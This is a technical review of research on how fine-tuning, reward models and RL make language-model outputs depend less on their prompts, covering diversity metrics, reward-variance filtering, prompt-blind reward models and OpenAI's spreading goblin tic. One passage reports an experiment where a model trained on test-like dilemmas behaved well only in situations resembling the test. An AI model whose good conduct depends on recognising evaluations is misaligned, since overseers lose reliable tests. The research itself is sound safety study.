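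Evidence on whether fine-tuning in general lowers sensitivity to the prompt is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 open models on multiple-choice questions and found instruction-tuned models less sensitive than base models. Chatterjee and colleagues, as described above, found the reverse for Llama 2 7B on open-ended requests. They measured the probability of whole responses, while Qin and colleagues measured how combinations of words in the question jointly affect the score of the right answer.

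Qin and colleagues' method also detects changes that a test of outputs misses. They made edits as slight as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt template. In the cases they plotted where the model's answer stayed the same, the effects of 60% to 80% of the important word combinations still reversed direction, more than doubled, or fell by more than half. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer will stay the same after another edit.

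Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, combined 12 prompt templates with 500 examples from each of several datasets. In the models they tested, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer, the template typically had more influence than the question on the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Some of that influence may not affect the answer, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers who see only text can also put every question in every template, then check whether the answers vary more between questions than between templates.

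### Diversity within and across prompts

Diversity scores compare whole responses, so the developer doesn't have to choose a feature as in paired tests. Researchers often use them to study the effects of fine-tuning. As described earlier, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety among responses to the same input much more than variety across inputs. Such comparisons are difficult partly because a score can be near its maximum before RLHF. In the supervised models, their word-level score was already close to its maximum for a single input, so it had little room to be higher across inputs. RLHF models also tend to write longer responses, and most diversity scores change with length.

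Comparing diversity within prompts to diversity across prompts is more informative than either measure alone, provided the score is an average over pairs of responses. If responses do not depend on the prompt, two responses to different prompts will be as alike, on average, as two responses to the same prompt. The four regimes from the first section illustrate this, with the chance that two responses match as the score.

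| Regime | Match, same prompt | Match, different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | 50% | 0% |
| Template collapse | 50% | 50% |
| Compressed reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| Low-entropy collapse | 100% | 100% |

One of Kirk and colleagues' scores is the average distance between the embeddings of outputs (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). After RLHF, this distance fell much more between outputs for the same input than between outputs for different inputs, so the gap between the two widened. Template collapse would have narrowed it. The result does not rule out a fixed style, because summaries of different posts have different subjects, which alone would keep the gap wide even if every summary had the same tone and outline. Using prompts on a single subject would make the comparison more sensitive to style.

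Comparing a model's responses to the same prompt can reveal a loss of diversity during post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family, across 15 tasks. The average embedding distance between responses fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final version trained to reason step by step and 0.11 in the final version trained to answer directly. The estimated number of effectively different responses among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

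On creative writing prompts, the reasoning version's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model was expressing a narrower range of content in more varied words, so a developer who measured only distinct word sequences would have seen an improvement.

Some of the lost variety was in incorrect responses. Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity among correct responses only. On a test of instructions with checkable constraints, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was a narrowing among correct responses. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained.

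But Karouzos and colleagues calculated every diversity score separately for each prompt and then averaged over prompts. These scores don't compare responses to different prompts, so they cannot show whether a model gave the same narrow set of responses to every prompt. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also cannot show which perspectives disappeared.

Low diversity is a fault only relative to some target. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use human responses as the target. They divide the probability that two independent model responses to the same prompt match by the same probability for human responses. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. On three large social surveys, three of their four models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 before fine-tuning. On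 programming problems, where they scored similarity in the structure of the code, the models started at 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on enough human responses moved the median ratios towards 1 in both settings.

Even a ratio of 1 does not show whether a model's answers depend on its input. Suppose people split 70–30 between "yes" and "no" on one survey question and 30–70 on another. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time on both questions has a ratio of 1 on each, even though it ignores which question it received.

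### Repeated phrases and sentence patterns

A phrase that recurs in responses to unrelated prompts can reveal a habit that an overall diversity score would hide. *Antislop* (2025) finds such phrases by comparing how often words and short word sequences appear in a model's creative writing with how often they appear in human writing. One version of Mistral Small produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in responses to 96 prompts. The resulting phrase lists are specific to a type of writing, so a list drawn from fiction would be of little use for business emails.

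A total count does not show whether a phrase depends on the context. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere. The habit was therefore strongly tied to context, but a third of the mentions came from outside the personality that OpenAI had rewarded for them. The rate outside that personality is the one to track for this fault, because a total mixes intended uses with unintended ones.

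Counting phrases misses sentences that share a structure but few words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part-of-speech tag and searched for sequences of four to eight tags that recurred across a set of texts. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

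Shaib and colleagues use three summaries of this repetition:

- The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one of the recurring patterns.
- Templates per token is the average number of patterns in a text divided by the average number of words, which corrects for the greater chance of finding a pattern in a longer text.
- The compression ratio is the size of all the tagged text divided by its size after a standard program has compressed it. Repetitive text compresses well and has a high ratio.

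Changing the sampling settings hardly affected the patterns. When OLMo-7B Instruct, an earlier open model, summarised film reviews, 96% to 98% of its summaries contained a six-tag template under every setting tested. All the prompts asked for the same kind of text, so the high rate does not show that the model ignored the reviews. A test of input dependence would add prompts that call for other forms, such as a recipe or a letter of complaint, and check whether the film-review patterns persist.

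The templates in a fine-tuned model's output may not come from fine-tuning. Shaib and colleagues found that 76% of the templates in model-written text also appeared in the pre-training data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text. OLMo's first saved checkpoint, from long before fine-tuning, was already better at predicting phrases that fit the templates than other phrases. To attribute a template to fine-tuning, a developer needs to know how often the starting model produces it on the same prompts.

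Sequences of eight tags are also too short to capture the outline of a whole response. A model might always open with sympathy, offer several suggestions and end with a question, using different sentences each time. Detecting this pattern requires a person or another model to label what each part of the response does.

### Errors by model judges

Developers often use a language model, called a judge, for this labelling because human labelling is slow and expensive. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of reassuring replies and 90% of all others, whatever the prompt. In the second case of the worked example, the measured rates would be 86% and 18% instead of 95% and 10%, and the measured mutual information would fall from 0.62 to 0.37 bits. Errors that are unrelated to the prompt can only lower the measured mutual information, so they make a model look less responsive than it is.

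Human labels on a sample of replies make it possible to correct for the judge's errors. If the judge detects a fraction h of reassuring replies and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, a reported rate r corresponds to a true rate of (r − f)/(h − f). For the bereavement message, this is (0.86 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 95%.

Errors that vary with the prompt are more dangerous because they can make a model seem to depend on its prompt when it doesn't. Suppose a model reassures 95% of users after both prompts. The judge detects all the reassurance in replies about a bereavement, because comfort is likely there, but misses 40% of it in replies about spreadsheets. It therefore reports rates of 95% and 57%, which give a mutual information of 0.16 bits although the true figure is zero. Hiding the prompt from the judge reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the reply usually reveals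 the topic. The developer should therefore estimate the judge's error rates separately for each type of prompt.

Judges are also sensitive to how their instructions are worded. The models in Choi's experiments were judging relevance, and before fine-tuning, the smallest model's ranking score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 across the ten paraphrases, while the largest model's ranged only from 0.69 to 0.73. Using the same judge and instruction at every checkpoint prevents a change in the judge from being mistaken for a change in the model. But if fine-tuning makes the model's reassurance briefer, the judge may start to miss it, and the reported rate will then fall even though the true rate has not. Labelling fresh replies by hand at several checkpoints would expose this error.

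Automatic scores for contradiction have a similar weakness. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier trained on single sentences, so they paired the sentences of two responses in order and compared each pair. If one response has an extra opening sentence, the sentences in every later pair may not correspond. Even a correct score can be hard to interpret. On questions about contested values, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 gave responses that contradicted one another on balance, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent.

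## How reward-based training weakens the link between prompt and response

Reinforcement learning keeps a model's responses tied to their prompts only if the rewards depend on the prompt. This condition can fail when all the responses to a prompt earn about the same reward, or when the reward model's score depends mostly on the response alone. Optimisation can then turn a slight preference for some feature into a habit that appears in nearly every response, and a habit that developers reward in one context can spread to others. Supervised fine-tuning can also weaken the link if the model doesn't need the context to produce the responses in its training examples.

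### Weak task signals

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts with low reward variance. For each prompt, the training algorithm samples several responses and works out the advantage of each, which is its reward minus the average for that prompt. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The resulting change to the model's parameters is the task gradient:

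g_task(x) = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Here A is the advantage, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make response y more likely.

In their version of Sokoban, each action reduces the reward by 0.1, placing a box on its target adds 1 and finishing the puzzle adds 10. Suppose an agent makes sixteen attempts at a puzzle with one box. If every attempt uses all ten actions and fails, each gets a reward of −1, so every advantage is zero and the task gradient vanishes. If one attempt succeeds in five actions, its reward is 10.5. Its advantage is about 10.8 and each failure's is about −0.7, so the update reinforces the successful attempt.

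The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a general limit:

‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ √Var(r|x) · √E[ ‖∇ log π(y|x)‖² ]

If the reward variance falls by a factor of 100, the largest possible task gradient falls by a factor of 10. The training objective also contains a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which favours varied responses. These two terms don't depend on the reward, so their gradient doesn't shrink with the reward variance. If the task gradient starts out nine times as large as theirs, they account for 10% of the combined size. If the task gradient then falls tenfold, they account for 53%.

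To check this, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the task gradient and the gradient from the KL and entropy terms in each group. The task gradient grew with reward variance, while the other gradient was about the same in every group. They say in one place that the task gradient nearly vanishes in the groups with the lowest variance, and in another that it is substantial but uninformative.

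The bound does not cover some common algorithms, which may explain the discrepancy. It assumes that the algorithm only subtracts the prompt's average reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Suppose fifteen of sixteen failed attempts earn −1 and the other earns −0.9 because it used one action fewer. After the division, its advantage is 3.75, the same as for the single success in the earlier example. GRPO can therefore produce a full-size update that reinforces a trivial difference, even when a prompt's reward variance is low. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a given amount of random noise in the rewards, the noise in this update is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

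### From weak signals to templates

It is less clear why weak task gradients should lead to templates. Wang and colleagues argue that the KL and entropy terms erase the differences between prompts because they apply to all prompts alike. But the KL penalty compares the model's responses to each prompt with the reference model's responses to the same prompt, and the reference model's responses normally do depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues also prove that a model that stays close enough to its reference on every prompt has nearly the same mutual information between prompt and response as the reference does.

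The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause. Mutual information is H(Z) − H(Z|X), so it falls whenever the diversity of responses to the same prompt, H(Z|X), grows by more than the diversity across all prompts, H(Z). The bonus directly raises H(Z|X) but does nothing specific to raise H(Z). At the extreme, it would make every possible response equally likely after every prompt.

The experiments only partly support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the KL and entropy terms, within-prompt diversity changed more than input dependence did, and very strong entropy bonuses made training unstable. But in another comparison, input dependence fell sharply in the baseline run and held steady in runs that used KL or entropy regularisation as the intervention. That result would be surprising if these terms were the main reason responses to different prompts become alike.

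Noise could also weaken the link between prompt and response, even without the regularisers. Updates that average to zero still move the parameters, and the expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. Wang and colleagues use this to illustrate why weak signals are harmful, but it does not explain why the drift would produce a shared template rather than some other fault.

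### Training on one quarter of the prompts

In the most direct test of reward variance, Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Sokoban four times. At each step, they ranked the prompts by reward variance and trained each run on only one quarter of them.

| Prompts used | Range of reward spread | Puzzles solved | Dependence measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
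| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Wang and colleagues label the spread as variance, but the values look like standard deviations. The single success in sixteen attempts described above gives a variance of about 8.3, which is higher than any value in the table, and a standard deviation of about 2.9. If the values are standard deviations, the upper half of the prompts had a mixture of successes and failures, and the lower half had almost no such mixture.

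Performance fell by nearly half between the second and third quarters, and the spread dropped to almost nothing. Wang and colleagues describe the decline in performance as monotonic, but it did not continue in the lowest quarter. Dependence did fall at every step. Entropy was not a useful warning sign, since the run with the lowest dependence had higher entropy than two of the others.

The runs probably differed in difficulty as well as reward variance, because at these success rates most prompts without variance are likely puzzles that the agent never solves. If the dependence measure here is retrieval accuracy over eight prompts, chance is 0.125, and even the worst run was far from complete collapse.

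### Filtering prompts by reward variance

If low-variance prompts do harm, leaving them out should help. Wang and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. With eight prompts whose variances are 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and three zeros, this filter would keep only the first two, which add up to 9 of the total 10. Filtering adds almost no computation, and it shortened each training step by 26% to 41% because fewer responses entered the update.

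Filtering raised the peak success rate in 30 of 40 combinations of task, algorithm, model and input type, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 2. Most of the losses were under one percentage point. On Sokoban with the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain was 8, 11, 16 or 20 points in different comparisons, so it is clearer that filtering helped than by how much. In the comparison with the largest gain, retrieval accuracy at the step of peak performance was 84% with the filter, compared with the 54% described earlier for the run without it.

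Filtering failed most clearly on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. With GRPO, it lowered success by 3 points in one setting and 5 in another. In the second setting, reward variance was similar for all the prompts (its standard deviation across prompts was only 0.33 times its mean), so the filter discarded data without separating good prompts from bad. The ratio was above 1.1 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped. Wang and colleagues propose checking this ratio before training, but three settings are little evidence for a rule.

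Filtering for high reward variance also fails when rewards vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the response. Wang and colleagues tested this by making movement in FrozenLake increasingly random. The filter clearly helped up to 50% randomness, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%, where luck determined most of the reward.

Two comparisons suggest that reward variance is only part of the explanation. In the first, an unfiltered run that sampled one response to each of 128 prompts solved 23.6% of Sokoban puzzles, the same share as a filtered run with sixteen responses to each of eight prompts. A wider range of prompts therefore helped as much as the filter did. In the second, peak performance was 29% when training on low-variance prompts alone, 44% on high-variance prompts, and 17% with no filter. Retrieval accuracy was 47% for the low-variance run, 89% for the high-variance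 run, and 54% for the unfiltered run, so the low-variance run performed better than the unfiltered one while depending less on its input.

Wang and colleagues also tried keeping every prompt but only the half of the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. The success rate rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the dependence measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A change that strengthens the reward signal can therefore raise the success rate while weakening the link between prompt and response.

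### Reward models that overlook the prompt

High reward variance does not help if the rewards favour the same kind of response after every prompt. A learned reward model can do this because of how developers train it. The usual method fits the probability that people prefer response a to response b:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that almost every pair of responses in a preference dataset appears with only one prompt. The reward model can therefore reduce its training loss by learning which response is better without using the prompt. They tested an existing reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of its training datasets, replacing each prompt with others chosen at random. The gaps between the rewards for the two responses stayed centred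 on their original values.

The swap exaggerates the fault somewhat. After a random swap, both responses are usually off topic, so still preferring the better-written one is not obviously wrong. A fairer test would use prompts that both responses could plausibly answer. Mao and colleagues do this when they define prompt-free reward, the part of the score that depends only on the response. They give more weight to prompts that were likely to produce the two responses.

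Let Δ(x) be the reward gap between two responses after prompt x. The prompt-free gap Δ₀ is the number that satisfies

E[ σ( Δ(x) − Δ₀ ) ] = 1/2

where the average is over those weighted prompts. Once the program subtracts Δ₀, the reward model has no overall preference between the two responses until it receives a prompt. What remains, Δ(x) − Δ₀, is the prompt-related gap. The left-hand side falls steadily as Δ₀ rises, so a simple search finds the solution without training another model.

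Suppose two prompts are equally likely. If the reward gap between two responses is 3 after one prompt and 1 after the other, the prompt-free gap is the average, 2, and the prompt-related gaps are 1 and −1. The first response scores higher after either prompt. If the gaps are 3 and −3, the prompt-free gap is zero, and which response scores higher depends entirely on the prompt.

Mao and colleagues used this split to choose training data. At each step, their method updates the reward model on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and postpones the rest. They first tested it on a dataset in which people had preferred the longer response in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly for those pairs and fell for the other 20%, as would happen if the model preferred longer responses. They then used RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model ranks the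 better of two responses higher. The ordinary reward model averaged 50.6%, about the level of guessing, and the new method averaged 55.8%.

In a second dataset, the preferred response depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues copied some of the pairs, reversed the preference, and added an instruction to the prompt that justified the reversal, such as a request for the shortest possible response. A reward model that used the prompt could learn from both versions. After training on the mixture, the ordinary reward model scored 46.4% and the new method scored 51.6%. The ordinary model scored 52.0% when trained on the original pairs alone. On ordinary preference data, with a reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the new method raised the average RewardBench score from 72% to 82%.

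Mao and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the reward into a sum of two parts may not suit every reward model. Some prompt-free reward is also useful, because clear sentences are better than garbled ones after nearly any prompt.

### Testing and correcting reward models

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark in which no response is best for every prompt. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same basic request, written in different styles, and each response has a prompt for which it is the best match. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Every prompt also has two paraphrases.

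In this design, a reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order each time, so it would be right in exactly half of the pairwise comparisons and pick the best of the four a quarter of the time. Among the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the best scores were 69.97% on pairwise comparisons and 49.27% on four-way choices. If a reward model used the prompt perfectly in some cases and ignored it in the others, those scores would mean that it used the prompt in about 40% of pairwise comparisons and about a third of four-way choices. Real errors will be more varied, but current reward models are clearly far from either ignoring the prompt completely or using it reliably.

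Zhou and Li also measured how often a reward model ranked responses the same way for all three phrasings of a prompt. The model with the best pairwise accuracy did so 58% of the time. As in other consistency tests, a model that ignores the prompt would score 100%. The benchmark varies only style, and language models wrote its prompts and responses. Zhou and Li did not train language models on these rewards, so the results do not show how much a language model learns to ignore the prompt when its reward model does.

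One remedy is to reward responses from which a program can recover the prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the response. They gave it four responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Features shared by all four probably come from the prompt, whereas length and flattery vary between responses and tend to average out. The decoder's squared error then acts as a penalty on the reward, so responses score lower when their prompts are harder to predict from them.

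To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues rewrote 300 good responses to be either longer or more sycophantic. The decoder had a lower error on the original than on the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. For a decoder trained on one response to each of 80,000 prompts, the figure was 83.3%, so several responses per prompt helped more than extra prompts. The decoder did no better than chance at distinguishing responses that people had preferred from those they had rejected. It measures a response's connection to the prompt and cannot replace human judgements of quality.

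With the penalty, a 9-billion-parameter reward model's overall RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. In a more specific test, reward models chose between lengthened responses that stayed on topic and lengthened ones that drifted from the question. The model without the penalty chose the on-topic response 50.0% of the time, which is chance level, and the model with it did so 64.2% of the time. The final responses improved only slightly. When each reward model picked the best of eight candidates, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

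The penalty also predictably lowers accuracy on safety questions, because a refusal contains little information about the harmful request and the decoder scores it as a poor match. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even though Lu and colleagues had switched off the penalty in extreme cases. Responses that restate the prompt may also inflate both the decoder's scores and retrieval accuracy.

Other methods try to remove unwanted influences on the reward instead of strengthening the prompt's influence. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise mutual information between the reward model's preferences and attributes such as length, format or sycophancy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that splits its internal representation into two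 parts and computes the reward from only one. Training discourages the other part from carrying information about the reward. The first approach requires developers to name each attribute in advance, so it would probably miss unexpected ones, such as a fondness for goblins.

### How a small reward gap becomes a habit

A slight bias in a reward model can have a large effect because optimisation multiplies it. The size of the effect follows from the objective in the first section, reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

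Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(y|x), which is r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β, must therefore be the same for every response. Setting it equal for two responses a and b and rearranging gives

π(a|x) / π(b|x) = [ π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) ] · exp(Δ/β), where Δ = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

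Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(Δ/β), where β is the penalty's weight. If β is instead defined as the inverse of that weight, the factor is exp(βΔ).

Suppose the reward model scores reassuring replies 0.2 higher than otherwise identical replies without reassurance. By the preference formula above, people would choose the reassuring version in only 55% of comparisons. If the reference model reassures 10% of the time, the optimal policy's rate of reassurance depends heavily on β.

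| KL weight β | Odds multiplied by | Rate of reassurance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

The effect on input dependence is just as large. In the earlier example, a model reassured 95% of users who reported a bereavement and 10% of those who asked about a spreadsheet, giving 0.62 bits of mutual information. A prompt-free gap of 0.2 with β at 0.05 raises these rates to 99.9% and 86%, and the mutual information falls to 0.07 bits. The odds of reassurance are still 171 times as high after the bereavement prompt as after the spreadsheet prompt, but this difference hardly shows in the rates because both are now close to their maximum.

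Amplification is harmful only when the reward gap does not depend on the prompt. If reassurance scored 0.2 higher than the alternative after the bereavement message and 0.2 lower after the spreadsheet question, the same training would raise the mutual information to 0.98 bits.

The derivation also clarifies the dispute over the KL and entropy terms by showing that, in theory, an entropy bonus can weaken input dependence where rewards are uninformative, while a KL penalty alone cannot. When all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, exp(Δ/β) is 1 and the optimum under the KL penalty is the reference model itself. Adding an entropy bonus of weight λ makes the optimum proportional to π_ref(y|x) raised to the power β/(β + λ), which is flatter than the reference. If β and λ are equal and the only choice is whether to reassure, the rates of 95% and 10% become 81% and 25%, and mutual information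 drops from 0.62 to 0.24 bits.

Training usually stops before the optimum, so the formula overstates the change in a short run. Repeated training can produce a larger change than the formula gives for one round. If developers use the trained model as the next reference and apply the same reward again, training multiplies the odds a second time. In the example with β at 0.05, the rate of reassurance for spreadsheet users would rise from 86% to 99.7%.

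### How OpenAI's goblins spread

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A reward that applies in one context can therefore change responses in others. OpenAI has described one example, its models' goblin metaphors, in unusual detail.

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not consider this especially alarming.

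The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation connected them to the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for most of the mentions of goblins. Its system prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor who undercut pretension and enjoyed the strangeness of the world. The prompt explained some of the whimsy, but not why mentions of goblins had increased from one model to the next.

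OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. The company had meant to reward a playful style, and it unintentionally rewarded creature words as part of that style.

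This did not explain the goblins in responses without the personality, since the reward applied only to responses with it. OpenAI tracked both kinds of response over training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. Multiplying the odds of a rare word by the same factor in both would have this effect. For example, tripling the odds would raise a word's frequency from 1% to about 3% of Nerdy responses, and from 0.01% to about 0.03% of other responses. The personality would still make the word about a hundred times more likely, so testing only whether goblins depended on the personality would not detect the spread.

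OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could carry such a habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the responses that the model generates during training.
4. Developers use some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

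The fourth step removes the original context. Once a response that mentions a goblin becomes a supervised example, training makes its words more likely whether or not the Nerdy reward still exists. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

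OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even compared with GPT-5.4's responses without the personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

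The parallel rise with and without the personality is good evidence that the habit spread during training. The evidence for the full loop is weaker. OpenAI found the tics in the supervised data, but it did not report comparing models trained with and without those examples. The continued rise in GPT-5.5 could have come from the reused responses, the reward itself, or both.

### When training stays too narrow

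Developers often have the opposite problem, where a trait they want everywhere appears only in situations like those in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

An experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) shows how this can mislead developers. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions). The model misbehaved less often on that test, but no less often on separate automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes the test less able to detect a remaining problem. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on fictional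 stories about admirable AI systems worked better. This material looked much less like the test, but the improvements carried over to other situations.

Narrow training produced the opposite fault from the goblin metaphors. The metaphors should have depended on the personality but came to appear without it, whereas narrow training made good conduct depend on whether a situation resembled a test, which it should not. A measure of total dependence would score this second fault as an improvement, because the response now carries more information about the context.

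The two cases also show that the range of contexts in the training data does not reliably predict how far a behaviour will spread. OpenAI rewarded a style under one optional personality and it spread to the rest of ChatGPT, while Anthropic trained directly for good conduct and the effect was largely limited to situations similar to the training examples. The reason is unclear because the cases involved different models, training methods and behaviours, and a word is much easier to reproduce than a moral disposition. Developers therefore have to measure a trained behaviour in contexts outside the training data as well as in those it covers.

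## When fine-tuning weakens instruction following and use of supplied text

After fine-tuning a model, developers often run an instruction-following benchmark, which measures how often the model obeys requests such as a word limit. A lower score doesn't by itself show that the model has stopped responding to its context as a whole. Most contexts contain more than instructions, and a model can stop responding to one part while still using the rest.

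### Instructions, documents and situations

Suppose a hotel's assistant has a system prompt that limits replies to 40 words, and a document that sets check-out at 2 pm, later than at most hotels. A guest writes that their child has been ill all night and asks when they have to leave. Three models could each fail in a different way:

- One ignores the instruction. It gives the right time and kindly offers help, but takes 150 words.
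- One ignores the document. Its reply is short and kind, but it gives the check-out time as 11 am, as at many other hotels.
- One ignores the situation. It gives the right time in under 40 words, then cheerfully suggests a last morning at the pool and spa.

The cheerful reply would pass a word count and a fact check, although its tone is clearly input-insensitive. A model can therefore become input-insensitive without its instruction-following score falling.

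The score can also fall while the model still responds to the instruction. Suppose a model writes 60 words when the limit is 40 and 120 when the limit is 80. It scores zero because it breaks both limits, but a reader can tell from the length of each reply which limit the model received. If the two limits are equally likely, the mutual information between limit and length is 1 bit, the maximum possible.

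### What checkable instructions catch and miss

IFEval, a widely used benchmark, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, keyword or length. Its prompt-level score counts a response only if it obeys every instruction in the prompt, while its instruction-level score counts each instruction separately. IFEval can catch losses that other benchmarks miss. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, a 2026 comparison of ways to select training examples, reports that selection improved results on knowledge and answer quality, but not on IFEval.

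Passing an instruction-following test does not show that the instruction had any effect. A model that always writes 30-word responses obeys limits of 40 and 80 words without using either. Developers can check for this by removing the instruction and measuring how often responses still comply. If 90% of responses stay under 100 words with the instruction and 85% do so without it, the instruction raises compliance by only five percentage points.

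A high IFEval score is also weak evidence that a model follows instructions in longer conversations. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a model that scored 90.5 on IFEval but only 31.1 on Multi-Challenge, which tests instructions over several turns, and 45.5 on AdvancedIF, which includes system prompts and requests with several constraints. After reinforcement learning on instruction following, the scores rose to 94.5, 55.8 and 62.9. The model was already too close to IFEval's maximum for that score to rise much. A developer couldn't tell from any of these scores whether the model's tone suited the hotel guest.

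### Instruction following after narrow fine-tuning

Training on a narrow set of facts can sharply lower IFEval scores. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models, each with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, on 9,600 questions and answers from either energy and engineering documents or recent biomedical articles. This gave six combinations of model and subject. They compared each fine-tuned model with its original on five general benchmarks.

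| Benchmark | Average change in accuracy (points) | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | −0.4 | – | – |

In the worst case, SmolLM3's accuracy on the new biomedical questions rose by 21 points, but its IFEval accuracy fell from 71% to 9%. Its MMLU score barely changed. Shi and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the model did not have to write anything.

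The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. The fine-tuned models gave short answers to other requests too. When a prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the original SmolLM3 wrote 155 words and followed the instruction. The fine-tuned version wrote one eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter.

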